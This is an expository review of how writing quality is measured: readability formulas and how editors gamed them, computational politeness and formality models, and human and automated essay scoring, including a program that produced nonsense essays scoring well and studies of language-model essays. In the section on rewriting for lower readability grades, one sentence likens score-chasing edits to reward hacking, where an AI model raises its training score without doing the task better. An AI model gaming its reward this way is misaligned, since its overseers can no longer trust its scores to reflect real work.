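Kahneman's advice on the final step has varied. In 2011 he told employers to hire the candidate with the highest total and to leave out the closed-eyes rating if they were making the decision themselves. The 2019 MIT Sloan Management Review article recommends scoring each aspect separately, then making an overall judgment without explicit weights, partly because the criteria may interact. Its main example is a venture capital firm whose results, it says, would take years to assess.

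### Where the formula fails

Meehl recognized that a formula can leave out a decisive fact. If an equation predicts that someone will go to the movies tonight, but that person has just broken a leg, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the equation. For a condolence letter, the equivalent would be learning that the person who supposedly died is still alive. But such facts are rare, and people think they have found one more often than they have. In several studies Kahneman mentions, people who could see the formula's prediction still did worse than the formula, because they overruled it when they shouldn't have.

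Cues that are a good sign in one case and a bad sign in another are a more serious problem for tone and style. Kuncel and colleagues write that nobody has observed the weights in a hiring formula suddenly turning from positive to negative. A good test score is still a good sign when the references are good too. Such reversals are easy to find in writing, as with Sibley's regular meter or the explanation in the late-parcel replies.

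Rewording a cue can sometimes settle whether it counts for or against a reply. For example, "contains an explanation" could become "explains the delay without making excuses", which should nearly always count in the reply's favor. But deciding whether an explanation sounds like an excuse takes an overall judgment, just as deciding whether the tone is warm does.

### When no separate outcome exists

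Many of the outcomes in this research are also overall impressions, such as commanders' evaluations of Kahneman's recruits, faculty ratings of the Oregon students and supervisors' ratings of employees. But these raters had seen the person at work and weren't simply repeating the interviewer's impression, so they could show that the interviewer had been wrong. A separate outcome can also reveal a weakness in the scores. Dover (2002), in *The Characterization and Prediction of Soldier Performance During Routine Service*, found that Israeli selection scores predicted combat soldiers' routine performance better than their performance in battle.

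Dawes's best-known example is closer to judging warmth, because it predicts how people feel. To predict whether couples were happy, he subtracted how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 couples who called themselves happy, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. In a second group, this difference correlated at 0.40 with happiness ratings.

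A third study found a correlation of 0.81, but its participants rated their happiness after they had kept count. One of them decided to get a divorce when she saw her totals. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore advises asking about happiness first. Similarly, if someone fills in a checklist for a letter and then rates the letter as a whole, the rating may agree with the checklist partly because the checklist influenced it.

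Dawes thought that adding up cues made sense even when nobody could measure the outcome. A graduate school may want students who will achieve "professional self-actualization". It can't define that precisely, but it can be fairly sure that intelligence and past accomplishments help. This reasoning depends on knowing whether each cue helps or hurts, and for warmth that can change from one message to the next.

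People's overall response is often the standard for warmth or style. A checklist may still predict most readers' response better than one reader's impression does, like the rule for delicate vases. But if nearly everyone finds a letter cold, there is no equivalent of a commander's report to show that the readers were wrong and the checklist was right.

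## Readability formulas

A letter's clarity can be tested by having people read it and answer questions about it, but its warmth has no comparable test. Since the 1920s, researchers have used reading tests to build formulas that estimate a text's difficulty from a few counts, such as average sentence length. Lawmakers and armies later required writers to reach particular scores on these formulas, and researchers tested whether rewriting texts to reach such scores made them easier to understand.

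### Fitting a formula to readers

*Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes a 1928 formula by Vogel and Washburne, who took 700 books that 37,000 children had said they liked. They counted features such as rare words and prepositions in each book, then looked for the weights that best predicted the average reading score of the children who had liked it. The predictions correlated 0.85 with the actual averages.

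In the 1940s Rudolf Flesch reduced the counts to two. The formula in *A new readability yardstick* (Flesch, 1948) gives higher scores to easier texts:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Flesch's *How to Write Plain English* sets a score of 60 on his readability formula as the minimum for plain English. A standard car insurance policy scored 10 and the US tax code −6. Flesch thought the formula worked because readers have to hold the ideas in a sentence in suspense until the period, so longer sentences take more mental work.

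The US Navy wanted a version that suited its own sailors and gave the result as a school grade. For *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975), 531 enlisted personnel took a standard reading test and a cloze test, in which people fill in missing words. The researchers had removed every fifth word from 18 passages in training manuals, and each person worked on nine of them. A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for example, if half the people who read at that level restored at least 35% of its missing words. Regression on the 18 grades then gave the formula:

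grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

This formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, was far off for some of the passages used to fit it. The cloze test put a passage on when to salute at grade 5.8, where the formula gives 9.3, and one on how rope is made at 16.1, where the formula gives 11.8. Sailors presumably knew about saluting already. The regression also had only nine passages per cue, fewer than the 15 to 20 that Dawes thought necessary.

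The condolence message about Ruth's kitchen has 27 words, 3 sentences and 36 syllables, so its grade is:

0.39 × 27/3 + 11.8 × 36/27 − 15.59 = 3.51 + 15.73 − 15.59 = 3.65

A child in the second half of third grade should therefore be able to read it. Scrambling the words within each sentence gives this: "Hungry of and I it nobody kitchen keep out how Ruth's got thinking of. Step on dinner Thursday I'm your on leaving. This answer need to no." The numbers of words, sentences and syllables haven't changed, so the grade is still 3.65. The definition claim therefore fails, because a text can have a low grade without being readable. This barely affects the prediction claim, because hardly anyone writes scrambled sentences.

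### Why two counts predict difficulty

In a paper in *Tri-Service Literacy and Readability* (Curran, 1980), the psychologist George Klare defended formulas as predictors. He distinguished causal variables, which make a text hard, from index variables, which only need to be easy to count and to correlate with difficulty. Words per sentence is a good index because it correlates 0.99 with a much more laborious measure of grammatical complexity. One formula that used only the percentage of one-syllable words and the number of sentences per 100 words correlated 0.88 with cloze scores on new data. Adding counts of pronouns and prepositions raised the correlation only to 0.89. Klare pointed out that psychologists can rarely predict success at work or school nearly as well.

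Correlations this high depend on comparing very easy texts with very hard ones, as Klare acknowledged. Anderson and Davison cite a study with a wide range of texts and readers, in which text features accounted for 80% to 85% of the variation in difficulty. When other researchers repeated it with seventh graders and texts meant for seventh graders, the figure fell to between 20% and 40%. The second result is the relevant one for a teacher choosing among seventh-grade books. Averaging results by grade, as is usual, also hides how much individual readers differ.

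In *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981) argued that formulas were no use even for rough screening. Formulas leave out how a text is organized, how much the reader must infer or already know, and why the person is reading. *Don't Forget the Bacon*, a picture book about a boy trying to remember a shopping list, scores grade 2.7 on one formula, but some fourth graders find it difficult because they have to work out when the boy is rehearsing the list and when he is trying to find his mistake.

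The critics also attacked the statistics. Researchers had checked many formulas only against earlier formulas, which were based on a set of reading exercises not designed to measure comprehension. In Klare's own review, just 39 of 65 studies found that formulas predicted how well or how fast people read. When 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of test instructions were, the sets they rated higher tended to have worse Flesch scores, with a correlation of −0.65.

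Nine sets of instructions is a very small sample, and 39 out of 65 is a poor record, though not a worthless one. Klare would have accepted much of the rest. Anderson and Davison report that he and Jeanne Chall, another leading readability researcher, told people to treat the scores as rough predictions and not to revise texts by them. A formula can reasonably flag an insurance policy that scores 10 for a closer look, but it is much less useful for choosing a book for a particular child.

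Anderson and Davison suggest that rare words predict difficulty because knowing them is a sign of background knowledge. In one experiment, Indian and American adults read a letter about an Indian wedding. Only two of its words, "sari" and "dhoti", would have been unfamiliar to any of the Americans, and neither mattered much to the story. But a test of those two words would have predicted very well who understood the letter, because it would have identified the readers who knew about Indian weddings. Replacing the words with "dress" and "cloth" would have given the Americans almost none of that knowledge.

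*Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) derives mathematically that the Flesch-Kincaid grade of a long text depends only on its mix of topics. The derivation assumes a standard statistical model in which a text's topics determine how likely each word is to appear.

### From estimate to requirement

Officials wanted a readability score they could enforce. The US Navy had 25 million pages of technical manuals in the 1970s and added or revised 400,000 a year, far too many to test on sailors. Expert judges could not replace testing because they disagreed about which texts were clear. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, report that two thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer regulations had specified a formula score. Military specifications increasingly did the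 same. The Air Force allowed nothing above a tenth-grade level in the narrative parts of the manuals for its C-5A transport plane. Some states would consider a series of school readers only if it met a formula's criteria.

The quickest way to improve a readability score is to add periods. Flesch told writers who wanted a higher score to "sprinkle periods over your piece of writing" and to replace words that have prefixes and suffixes. In the report that introduced their formula, Kincaid and colleagues warned that anyone can cut sentences in two, but said that word length is harder to manipulate. According to Anderson and Davison, editors under pressure to make a text easier split complex sentences and swapped hard words for simple ones.

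Bruce and colleagues give an example from a series of school texts. In the original sentence, a tree damaged by fire will "heal its own wounds by growing new bark over the burned part". The adapted version ends that sentence after "wounds" and describes the new bark in a second sentence, beginning "It will grow". By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, the full original sentence is at grade 8.3 and the two new ones are at grade 3.3. But the word "by" made it clear that growing bark is how the tree heals, and children now have to infer this.

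Two sentences can be ambiguous without a word to connect them. "I moved the switch. The lights went off" could mean that moving the switch turned the lights off, or that someone moved the switch because the lights had gone off. Anderson and Davison describe experiments in which fifth graders, eighth graders and college students understood such pairs better when "because" was included, even though it made the sentences longer.

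### Rewriting for a lower grade

Duffy and U'Ren tested whether simplifying a text helps when the writer does it conscientiously. They took eight passages from a standard reading test and made three new versions of each. One replaced unfamiliar words with ones from lists of common words. Another broke everything into simple sentences, so that "a drizzling rain, which fell without intermission, added to the obscurity" became "A drizzling rain added to the obscurity. It fell without intermission." The third did both, which lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 11.5 to 5.5.

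Navy recruits then read the passages under different conditions:

- In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before reading and answered them afterward. Easier words raised correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, and shorter sentences had no reliable effect.
- In the second, 571 recruits worked under severe time pressure. Among the weakest readers, easier words raised the score from 26.0% to 30.7%.
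- In the third, 124 recruits filled in missing words. The original and the fully simplified version differed by 1.5 percentage points.
- In the fourth, 244 recruits saw the questions only after the passage was gone. Easier words improved the weaker readers' performance by 13 percent, the one effect large enough to matter in practice.

Even in the fourth experiment, the formula ranked the revised versions incorrectly. Changing only the words helped more than changing both words and sentences, although it lowered the grade level much less.

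A fifth analysis used the results of the first and fourth experiments to check whether the formula still predicted which of the eight passages were harder. A negative correlation means that recruits gave fewer correct answers on passages with higher grades:

| Version | Words per sentence | Average grade | Correlation, questions seen first | Correlation, questions seen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
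| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| Easier words | 22.0 | 10.1 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Shorter sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | −0.77 | −0.84 |

Correlations based on eight passages are unreliable, but the formula predicted difficulty fairly well in three of the four versions. Even so, lowering a passage's grade level by six years barely helped most readers. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a careful writer uses simple words and sentences, but also organizes the material well and gives examples. If so, short sentences are partly a sign of care, and an editor who only shortens sentences improves the formula's score without improving the organization or adding examples. Reward hacking in AI training is similar, in that a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

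Simplification did better in other experiments. In a paper in *Tri-Service Literacy and Readability*, Klare counts 36 that changed a text's readability and measured comprehension. The change made a significant difference in 19, had mixed results in 6, and made no significant difference in 11. All 11 of those were unpublished theses or dissertations, so the published studies alone gave too favorable a picture. Klare thought that simplification fails when readers are highly motivated or have plenty of time. In one study, students understood an easier version of a text about enzymes better than a harder one, but the difference wasn't significant among students who could win five dollars for a high score. This can't explain the Navy results, because Duffy and U'Ren chose the conditions under which simplification was most likely to help.

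Comprehension can also improve without a better readability score. Anderson and Davison describe two revisions of instructions to juries. One shortened the words and sentences, and people remembered the instructions no better, or in some cases worse. The other brought out the important points and cut distractions, which improved recall with little change in the score. In another study, researchers clarified the pronouns and the links between events in two children's stories. Third graders then remembered the main points better, though the revision had raised the stories' grade level by one.

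Davison and Kantor (1982) compared four texts written mainly for adults with adaptations for less skilled readers, analyzing each change. Some changes that seemed designed to satisfy a formula, such as splitting complex sentences, made the text harder to follow. The adaptations worked best when the adapter, like a conscientious writer, paid attention to the order of ideas and to what readers already knew. Because the study analyzed wording, it explains how a text with a lower grade level can be harder to read, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

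One condition Bruce and colleagues set for using a formula is that the text be "honestly written", meaning that its writer was trying to communicate, not to satisfy the formula. A law that requires a certain score makes that condition much harder to meet. The optimization claim therefore doesn't hold in general for these formulas, though simplifying a text sometimes helps.

### Teachers' judgments and language models

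Newer measures use many more features of a text, and researchers often fit them to people's judgments of difficulty. For the CLEAR corpus, a collection of nearly 5,000 excerpts for school readers, Scott Crossley and colleagues showed teachers pairs of excerpts and asked which one students would find easier. They then used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each excerpt. In the model's usual form, the chance that a teacher picks an excerpt with score a over one with score b is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when a is one point higher than b.

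Comparing two texts is easier than assigning a grade to one, but the result is still the teachers' estimate of what students would understand. *Assessing Readability Formulas in the Wild* (2023) reports that newer formulas that use more linguistic features predict human judgments better than traditional ones.

Language models do better still on some texts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability measures with people's ratings of plain-language summaries of complex documents. Most of the measures, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with the ratings. The best language model had a correlation of 0.56, which leaves more than two thirds of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Language models were also better at detecting how much background knowledge a summary required.

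*Towards Empowering Consumers through Sentence-level Readability Scoring in German ESG Reports* (2026) tested ways to predict readers' ratings of sentences in German company reports. Sentence length alone predicted the ratings poorly, and formulas that added other counts did better. A language model ranked the sentences most accurately by Kendall's tau, but scored them too low on average. XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the ratings, came closest to the readers' actual scores. The raters disagreed about one short, simple sentence because it made sense only with the text before it, which they had seen and the models had not.

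A measure that matches readers' ratings more closely may not match their comprehension more closely, since people can find a text clear and still misunderstand it. These studies also used texts that already existed. An experiment like Duffy and U'Ren's would be needed to test whether readers understand a text better after someone has rewritten it to get a higher score from a language model.

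## Computer models of politeness and formality

Politeness and formality are probably the tonal qualities a checklist has the best chance of capturing, because linguists have listed many of the words and constructions that signal them. A program can find "would you mind" in a message much more easily than warmth. Researchers have also collected thousands of human ratings of both qualities, so they can test how well the markers predict those ratings.

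### Face and the strategies that protect it

Most lists of politeness markers go back to a linguistic theory set out in *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987). According to the theory, everyone has a public self-image, or "face", with two sides. People want others to like and approve of them (positive face), and they want to be free from impositions (negative face). Criticism threatens positive face, and requests threaten negative face.

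Someone who wants a window closed can say so bluntly: "Close the window." Positive politeness adds friendliness or solidarity, as in "Let's close that window, shall we?" Negative politeness plays down the imposition, as in "Sorry to bother you, but could you close the window?" The speaker can also go "off record" and only hint: "It's cold in here." According to the theory, people choose more cautious strategies as the weight of the threat increases:

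W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious the imposition is. "Close the window" may therefore be fine between sisters but rude to a stranger. A program given only the words can identify the politeness strategy, but it often can't determine D or P. A very elaborately polite request can also seem overdone, and from a boss to a junior employee it may sound sarcastic.

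### Requests on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) turned the theory into features that a program can detect. The researchers collected ratings for 10,957 requests that people had written on Wikipedia and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each request had two sentences, the second a question. Five raters in the United States imagined receiving it by email from a co-worker and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". The researchers standardized each rater's scores and averaged the five for each request.

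The raters agreed mainly on the most and least polite requests. Among Wikipedia requests, all five chose the same side of the scale for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters.

The researchers then used a grammatical parser and word lists to find 20 markers in the Wikipedia requests. This table lists some of the markers, with the average rating of the requests that contained each one and the share of those requests that fell in the most polite quarter. A random sample of requests would have an average rating of 0 and 25% in that quarter.

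| Marker | Example | Average rating | In most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 | 78% |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 | 70% |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you", "Would you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 | 53% |
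| "Can" or "will" | "Can you", "Will you" | 0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| Insisting on facts | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

"Please" counts toward politeness in the middle of a sentence but against it at the beginning. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest that in mid-sentence it usually accompanies another softener, such as "could you", while at the start it usually introduces a command, which can make it seem insincere. Once this interaction has been identified, a checklist can handle it by treating the two positions as separate items.

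The figures are averages for requests that contain a marker, and they don't measure the effect of adding one. Part of the 0.49 for "please" presumably comes from the "could you" before it. Adding markers can also make a request less polite. Most people would find this invented request insulting, even though it contains gratitude, an apology, "could" and a mid-sentence "please": "I really appreciate your effort. Sorry to bother you again, but could you please try reading the question this time?"

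To test the markers, the researchers trained a statistical classifier to separate the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. One version used only the words in each request, and another added the markers. For comparison, three new people rated every request, and the researchers counted how often their average rating fell on the same side as the original average.

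| Trained on | Tested on | Words only | Words and markers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange | 74.5% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | 64.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |
| Stack Exchange | Wikipedia | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.7% |

These accuracies show what a 2013 classifier could do, and they exclude the middle half of the requests, where people disagreed. The comparisons between rows are still informative. The classifier with markers came within three points of people on requests from the source it was trained on and fell 11 to 13 points behind them on requests from the other source. The markers always added three or four points, but they didn't reduce the drop between sources.

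Both versions used the individual words, so the test can't show how well the markers would transfer on their own. Aljanaideh (2025), in *Speech Act Patterns for Improving Generalizability of Explainable Politeness Detection Models*, attributes this kind of drop to features that pick out words peculiar to one source. If that is right, a list of broad strategies should transfer better than a list of phrases, though the strategies will also be harder for a program to detect.

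### A formula for formality

Formality has a much simpler measure. Heylighen and Dewaele (2002), in *Variation in the contextuality of language*, start from how much a reader must know from outside a text to understand it. Pronouns leave a lot to the context, while nouns spell things out. The documentation for *formality*, a function in the programming language R, gives the resulting score as:

F = 50 × ((f − c) / (f + c) + 1)

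Here f is the number of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and c is the number of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The score runs from 0 to 100, with 100 the most formal.

"The driver left the parcel at the wrong house" has eight words of the first kind and one of the second, so F = 50 × (7/9 + 1) = 88.9. "He just left it there with somebody" has one of the first kind and six of the second, so F = 50 × (−5/7 + 1) = 14.3. The second sentence depends more on context, but few people would call the first very formal. Changing "driver" to "idiot" also leaves its score at 88.9. Heylighen and Dewaele warned that the measure needs a few hundred words to be even minimally reliable.

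Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, fitted a model to people's ratings instead. Five people scored each sentence from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). They had only a brief description of formal language and instructions to follow their instincts, so the model predicts impressions of formality without trying to define it. It used 11 groups of features, including word sequences, grammar, punctuation and capital letters. The table gives correlations between each measure's ranking of the sentences and the human ranking:

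| Measure | Yahoo Answers | Blogs | Emails | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality score | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Word sequences alone | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| All 11 feature groups | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Sentence length predicted formality better than the formality score did in every genre. The comparison is a little unfair because the score wasn't designed for single sentences. The full model predicted formality best in every genre, though even people agreed poorly about how formal the news sentences were.

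A second test held the content roughly constant. People rewrote 1,000 informal sentences from Yahoo Answers to make them more formal, and each measure was then used to pick out the rewritten version. The Flesch-Kincaid grade identified it 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so its correlation of 0.45 was probably due largely to differences in subject matter. The full model identified it 88% of the time. Pavlick and Tetreault take this as evidence that the model detects subtle differences in style. But in a sample of 100 rewrites, half changed the capitalization and 39% changed the punctuation, so the model could have identified many of them without detecting anything subtle.

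The model also performed worse on unfamiliar genres. With equal amounts of training data, a model trained on news had a correlation 0.23 lower on Yahoo Answers than one trained on Yahoo Answers. A model trained on Yahoo Answers had a correlation only 0.06 lower on news than one trained on news, perhaps because Yahoo Answers contains a wider range of styles. Capital letters and punctuation were also far more informative on Yahoo Answers than in emails or blogs.

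### Irony and other languages

A polite or formal sentence can be hostile. Pavlick and Tetreault found a correlation of only 0.14 between formality and politeness in the Stanford data. One of their examples is a sarcastic post that thanks someone for pointing out "that atoms, neutrons and protons are merely scientific assumptions". Gratitude has the highest average politeness score of all the Stanford markers, so a checklist that counted thanks would raise this post's score for its sarcastic thanks.

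Irony is a problem in Arabic as well, where the word *salamat* can wish someone well or mean "good riddance". For *ADAB*, Al-Khalifa, Ghezaiel and colleagues (2026) had two linguists label 10,000 Arabic texts as polite, neutral or impolite. The linguists had to distinguish prayers for a person from prayers against one, which can take the same form. Even the best model mistook a criticism that began with "Glory be to God" for a neutral remark.

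Some knowledge of politeness carries over between languages. Srinivasan and Choi (2022), in *TyDiP*, collected 500 rated examples in each of nine languages and found that multilingual models could judge politeness fairly well without training examples in the language, though much less accurately than humans.

### Language models and feature models

Al-Khalifa and colleagues tested three kinds of model against the linguists' labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the polite, neutral and impolite categories. The best classifier built on word frequencies scored 0.71, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model given three labeled examples. MARBERT, a smaller model pretrained on Arabic social media posts and then trained on the linguists' labels, scored 0.86.

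With one example or none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.29. A model would get the same score by calling every text neutral, so the prompt may have been the problem. The researchers didn't try to find the best prompts, and the study is weak evidence of what newer models can do. MARBERT also had an advantage because it learned from these two linguists' labels of texts from these websites.

*Is That Polite?*, a University of Gothenburg thesis on Mandarin, also found that BERT, an older and smaller model, did better than large language models. The large models relied heavily on exclamation marks and strong wording, and had trouble with hedging and indirectness. A model can therefore process a whole message and still rate it mainly on features that a simple checklist would count.

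Large models have been more successful at writing tactful remarks. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three language models to give feedback on performances such as a piano recital. They told each writer how good the performance was and set a goal, such as being informative or kind. Other people then compared the replies and preferred the models' in 66% of trials.

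The models used more hedging and other negative politeness than people did, even where people tended to build rapport. A checklist that rewarded people's usual mix of strategies might have favored the replies that evaluators liked less. Earlier experiments had emphasized softened criticism such as "it wasn't terrible", but participants had to choose from a fixed set of phrases. When people could write freely, they used such negation in only 35 of the 527 responses that judged a performance with an adjective.

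### Averages and single remarks

Markers work best for comparing large groups of messages. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues ran their classifier on 181,000 requests from the programming site Stack Overflow. The most polite quarter included 32% of the requests from people who had asked the original question, compared with 20% of those from other users. This fits the theory, because people who ask a question depend on others for an answer. On Wikipedia, editors became less polite after winning an election to administrator. Smaller samples with human ratings gave the same results. The classifier misjudges many individual requests, but over thousands of them some of its errors cancel out.

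Errors can't average out over a single remark, and the remark's effect depends on who receives it. The Stanford raters imagined a co-worker every time, whatever the real relationship, so their scores don't show how the actual recipients felt. Raters also differ from one another. In *Gender and Politeness Perception*, Aljanaideh looks for word patterns on which men and women disagree about politeness, a difference that an average rating hides.

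It may not even be possible to tell from the words which strategy the speaker used. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort remarks into Brown and Levinson's four strategies. It matched human labels on 91% of 43 rewritten remarks from a game, but on only 70% of 135 feedback remarks from Zhao and Hawkins's study. In the second set, it correctly labeled all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones.

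Li and colleagues attribute the misses to the fact that the human labelers had been told the speaker's real opinion of the performance, while the model had only the remark. "It was interesting" may be sincere praise from someone who enjoyed a recital or a tactful remark from someone who was bored. A model can learn which meaning is more common after recitals, but it can't determine from those three words which one a particular speaker intended.

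## Scoring essays and stories

Readers of student essays can disagree about almost any paper, whereas people who rated requests for politeness at least agreed about the extremes. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 readers graded the same 300 papers by college freshmen, with nine possible grades. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers let them apply their own standards. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94% got at least seven. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31.

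The researchers then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that could explain many correlations, to the correlations between readers. Each pattern stood for a group of readers who graded alike, and the researchers found five of these "schools of thought". Haswell (2014), in *Review Essay*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and "flavor", roughly the personality of the writing. An earlier analysis, Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), had found broad agreement and three weak groups, but it used only 20 readers and 38 essays, so the groups could have been due to chance.

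Paul Diederich of the Educational Testing Service later turned the factors into a scale with eight criteria, each worth up to five points before weighting. Researchers used it for more than two decades. Critics accused him of reducing writing to a formula, but Haswell argues that Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences, not to produce a single score for a paper.

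The factors came from differences between readers, so they don't show how much each criterion should count. When a scale gives ideas twice the weight of wording, its designer has decided whose preferences matter more. Teachers who use the scale may agree more, but that doesn't show that the readers who cared most about wording were wrong.

### Holistic, analytic and comparative scoring

Diederich's readers gave each paper a single holistic grade. Readers with similar backgrounds agree more. According to Thompson's *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, English teachers agree consistently when they quickly sort papers by general impression, though researchers don't know which qualities determine the sorting.

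Averaging several readers also helps. If r is the reliability of one reader, the reliability of an average of k readers is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the scores of any two readers correlate at r = 0.31, the average score of nine readers has a reliability of 0.80 (2.79 / 3.48). A panel can therefore give a stable score even when any two of its members disagree widely.

Analytic scoring is meant to make individual raters more consistent by having them score named aspects separately. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, cite a review that found both holistic and analytic rubrics acceptably reliable when the raters had been trained. Other studies they cite found that raters still interpret the same criteria differently. Bouwer and colleagues also question whether separate scores add up to the quality of a text, since its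 features may not be independent.

The separate scores may also be highly correlated, either because of a halo effect or because students who organize their essays well also tend to spell well. The choice of weights would then matter even less than it did in Dawes's comparisons.

In comparative judgment, raters see two texts and choose the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns many of these choices into a score for each text, as it did for the CLEAR excerpts. A rater who is harsh or avoids extreme grades can't distort the result, because nobody gives grades. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analyzed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per text and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Diederich's much lower figure of 0.31 isn't directly comparable, because it measured agreement between two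 single readers, while a comparative score pools many judgments.

Bouwer and colleagues compared two ways of scoring 183 texts in which Belgian schoolchildren described a school to an alien. Some raters compared pairs of texts, and others compared each text with five benchmark texts of increasing quality. Both groups had a list of criteria, including structure and word choice, but were told not to score them separately. Each method gave highly consistent results, and the two agreed well, although the benchmark scores bunched toward the middle. The researchers had first corrected the spelling and punctuation, which removed one possible source of disagreement between raters.

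### Programs that score essays

A computer program can give the same essay the same score every time. In the 1960s Ellis Page, an educational psychologist, built the first essay-scoring program, which counted features such as essay length, commas and uncommon words, and used weights fitted to teachers' grades. Page called the countable features "proxes", because they approximated the qualities teachers cared about, which he called "trins", for intrinsic. Klare drew the same distinction in readability research, between index and causal variables. Page reported that the program's scores matched teachers' grades about as well as the teachers' grades matched one another.

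Later programs analyzed grammar, vocabulary and essay structure, but still relied heavily on features that usually accompany good writing. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator to show what happens when those features appear in bad writing. It takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words and sentences. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that a commercial scoring program gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 points out of 6.

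Like the scrambled message about Ruth's kitchen, nonsense essays disprove the claim that checklist items define quality. They barely affect the claim that those items predict human ratings, because students rarely write such essays. Predictions are at greater risk from students who learn what the program rewards and pad sensible essays with long words. Many testing organizations reduce this risk by having a person grade each essay too, and adding another reader when the two scores differ widely.

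### A Korean rubric and essays by AI

Language models can write essays in which qualities that usually go together in student writing come apart. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined scores for six essays by Korean students and 24 by four language models. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all date from 2024 or earlier. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The students' essays averaged 53.44 and the models' 71.79, a gap of 18.35 points. These are some of the criteria behind it:

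| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Creative wording or style | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
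| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register, which models rarely get wrong, account for 44.7% of the gap. An essay gets all ten points for spelling if fewer than 1% of its words contain errors. All 72 ratings of the models' essays gave full marks for spelling, and 70 gave full marks for register.

But the models would still lead by about ten points without those two criteria, because they also scored higher on evidence, structure and several other criteria. The two creativity criteria would need nearly six times their present weight to close the gap.

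Giving creativity that much weight would also make the total depend on scores the readers couldn't agree on. Park and Han measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, counts one reader's being consistently harsher as disagreement. The figures are for a single reader and for the average of all three:

| Score | One reader | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
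| Total | 0.605 | 0.821 |
| Creative content | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| Creative wording or style | 0.158 | 0.361 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.091 | 0.231 |

According to the formula for averaging readers, three readers would be enough for a reliability of about 0.80 on the total. Reaching the same reliability would take 18 readers for creative content and 40 for natural phrasing. These estimates are rough because the data are also consistent with no agreement at all on the last three rows. For natural phrasing, one reader rated every model above the students, another rated the students above every model, and the third rated the students level with GPT-4o and above the other models.

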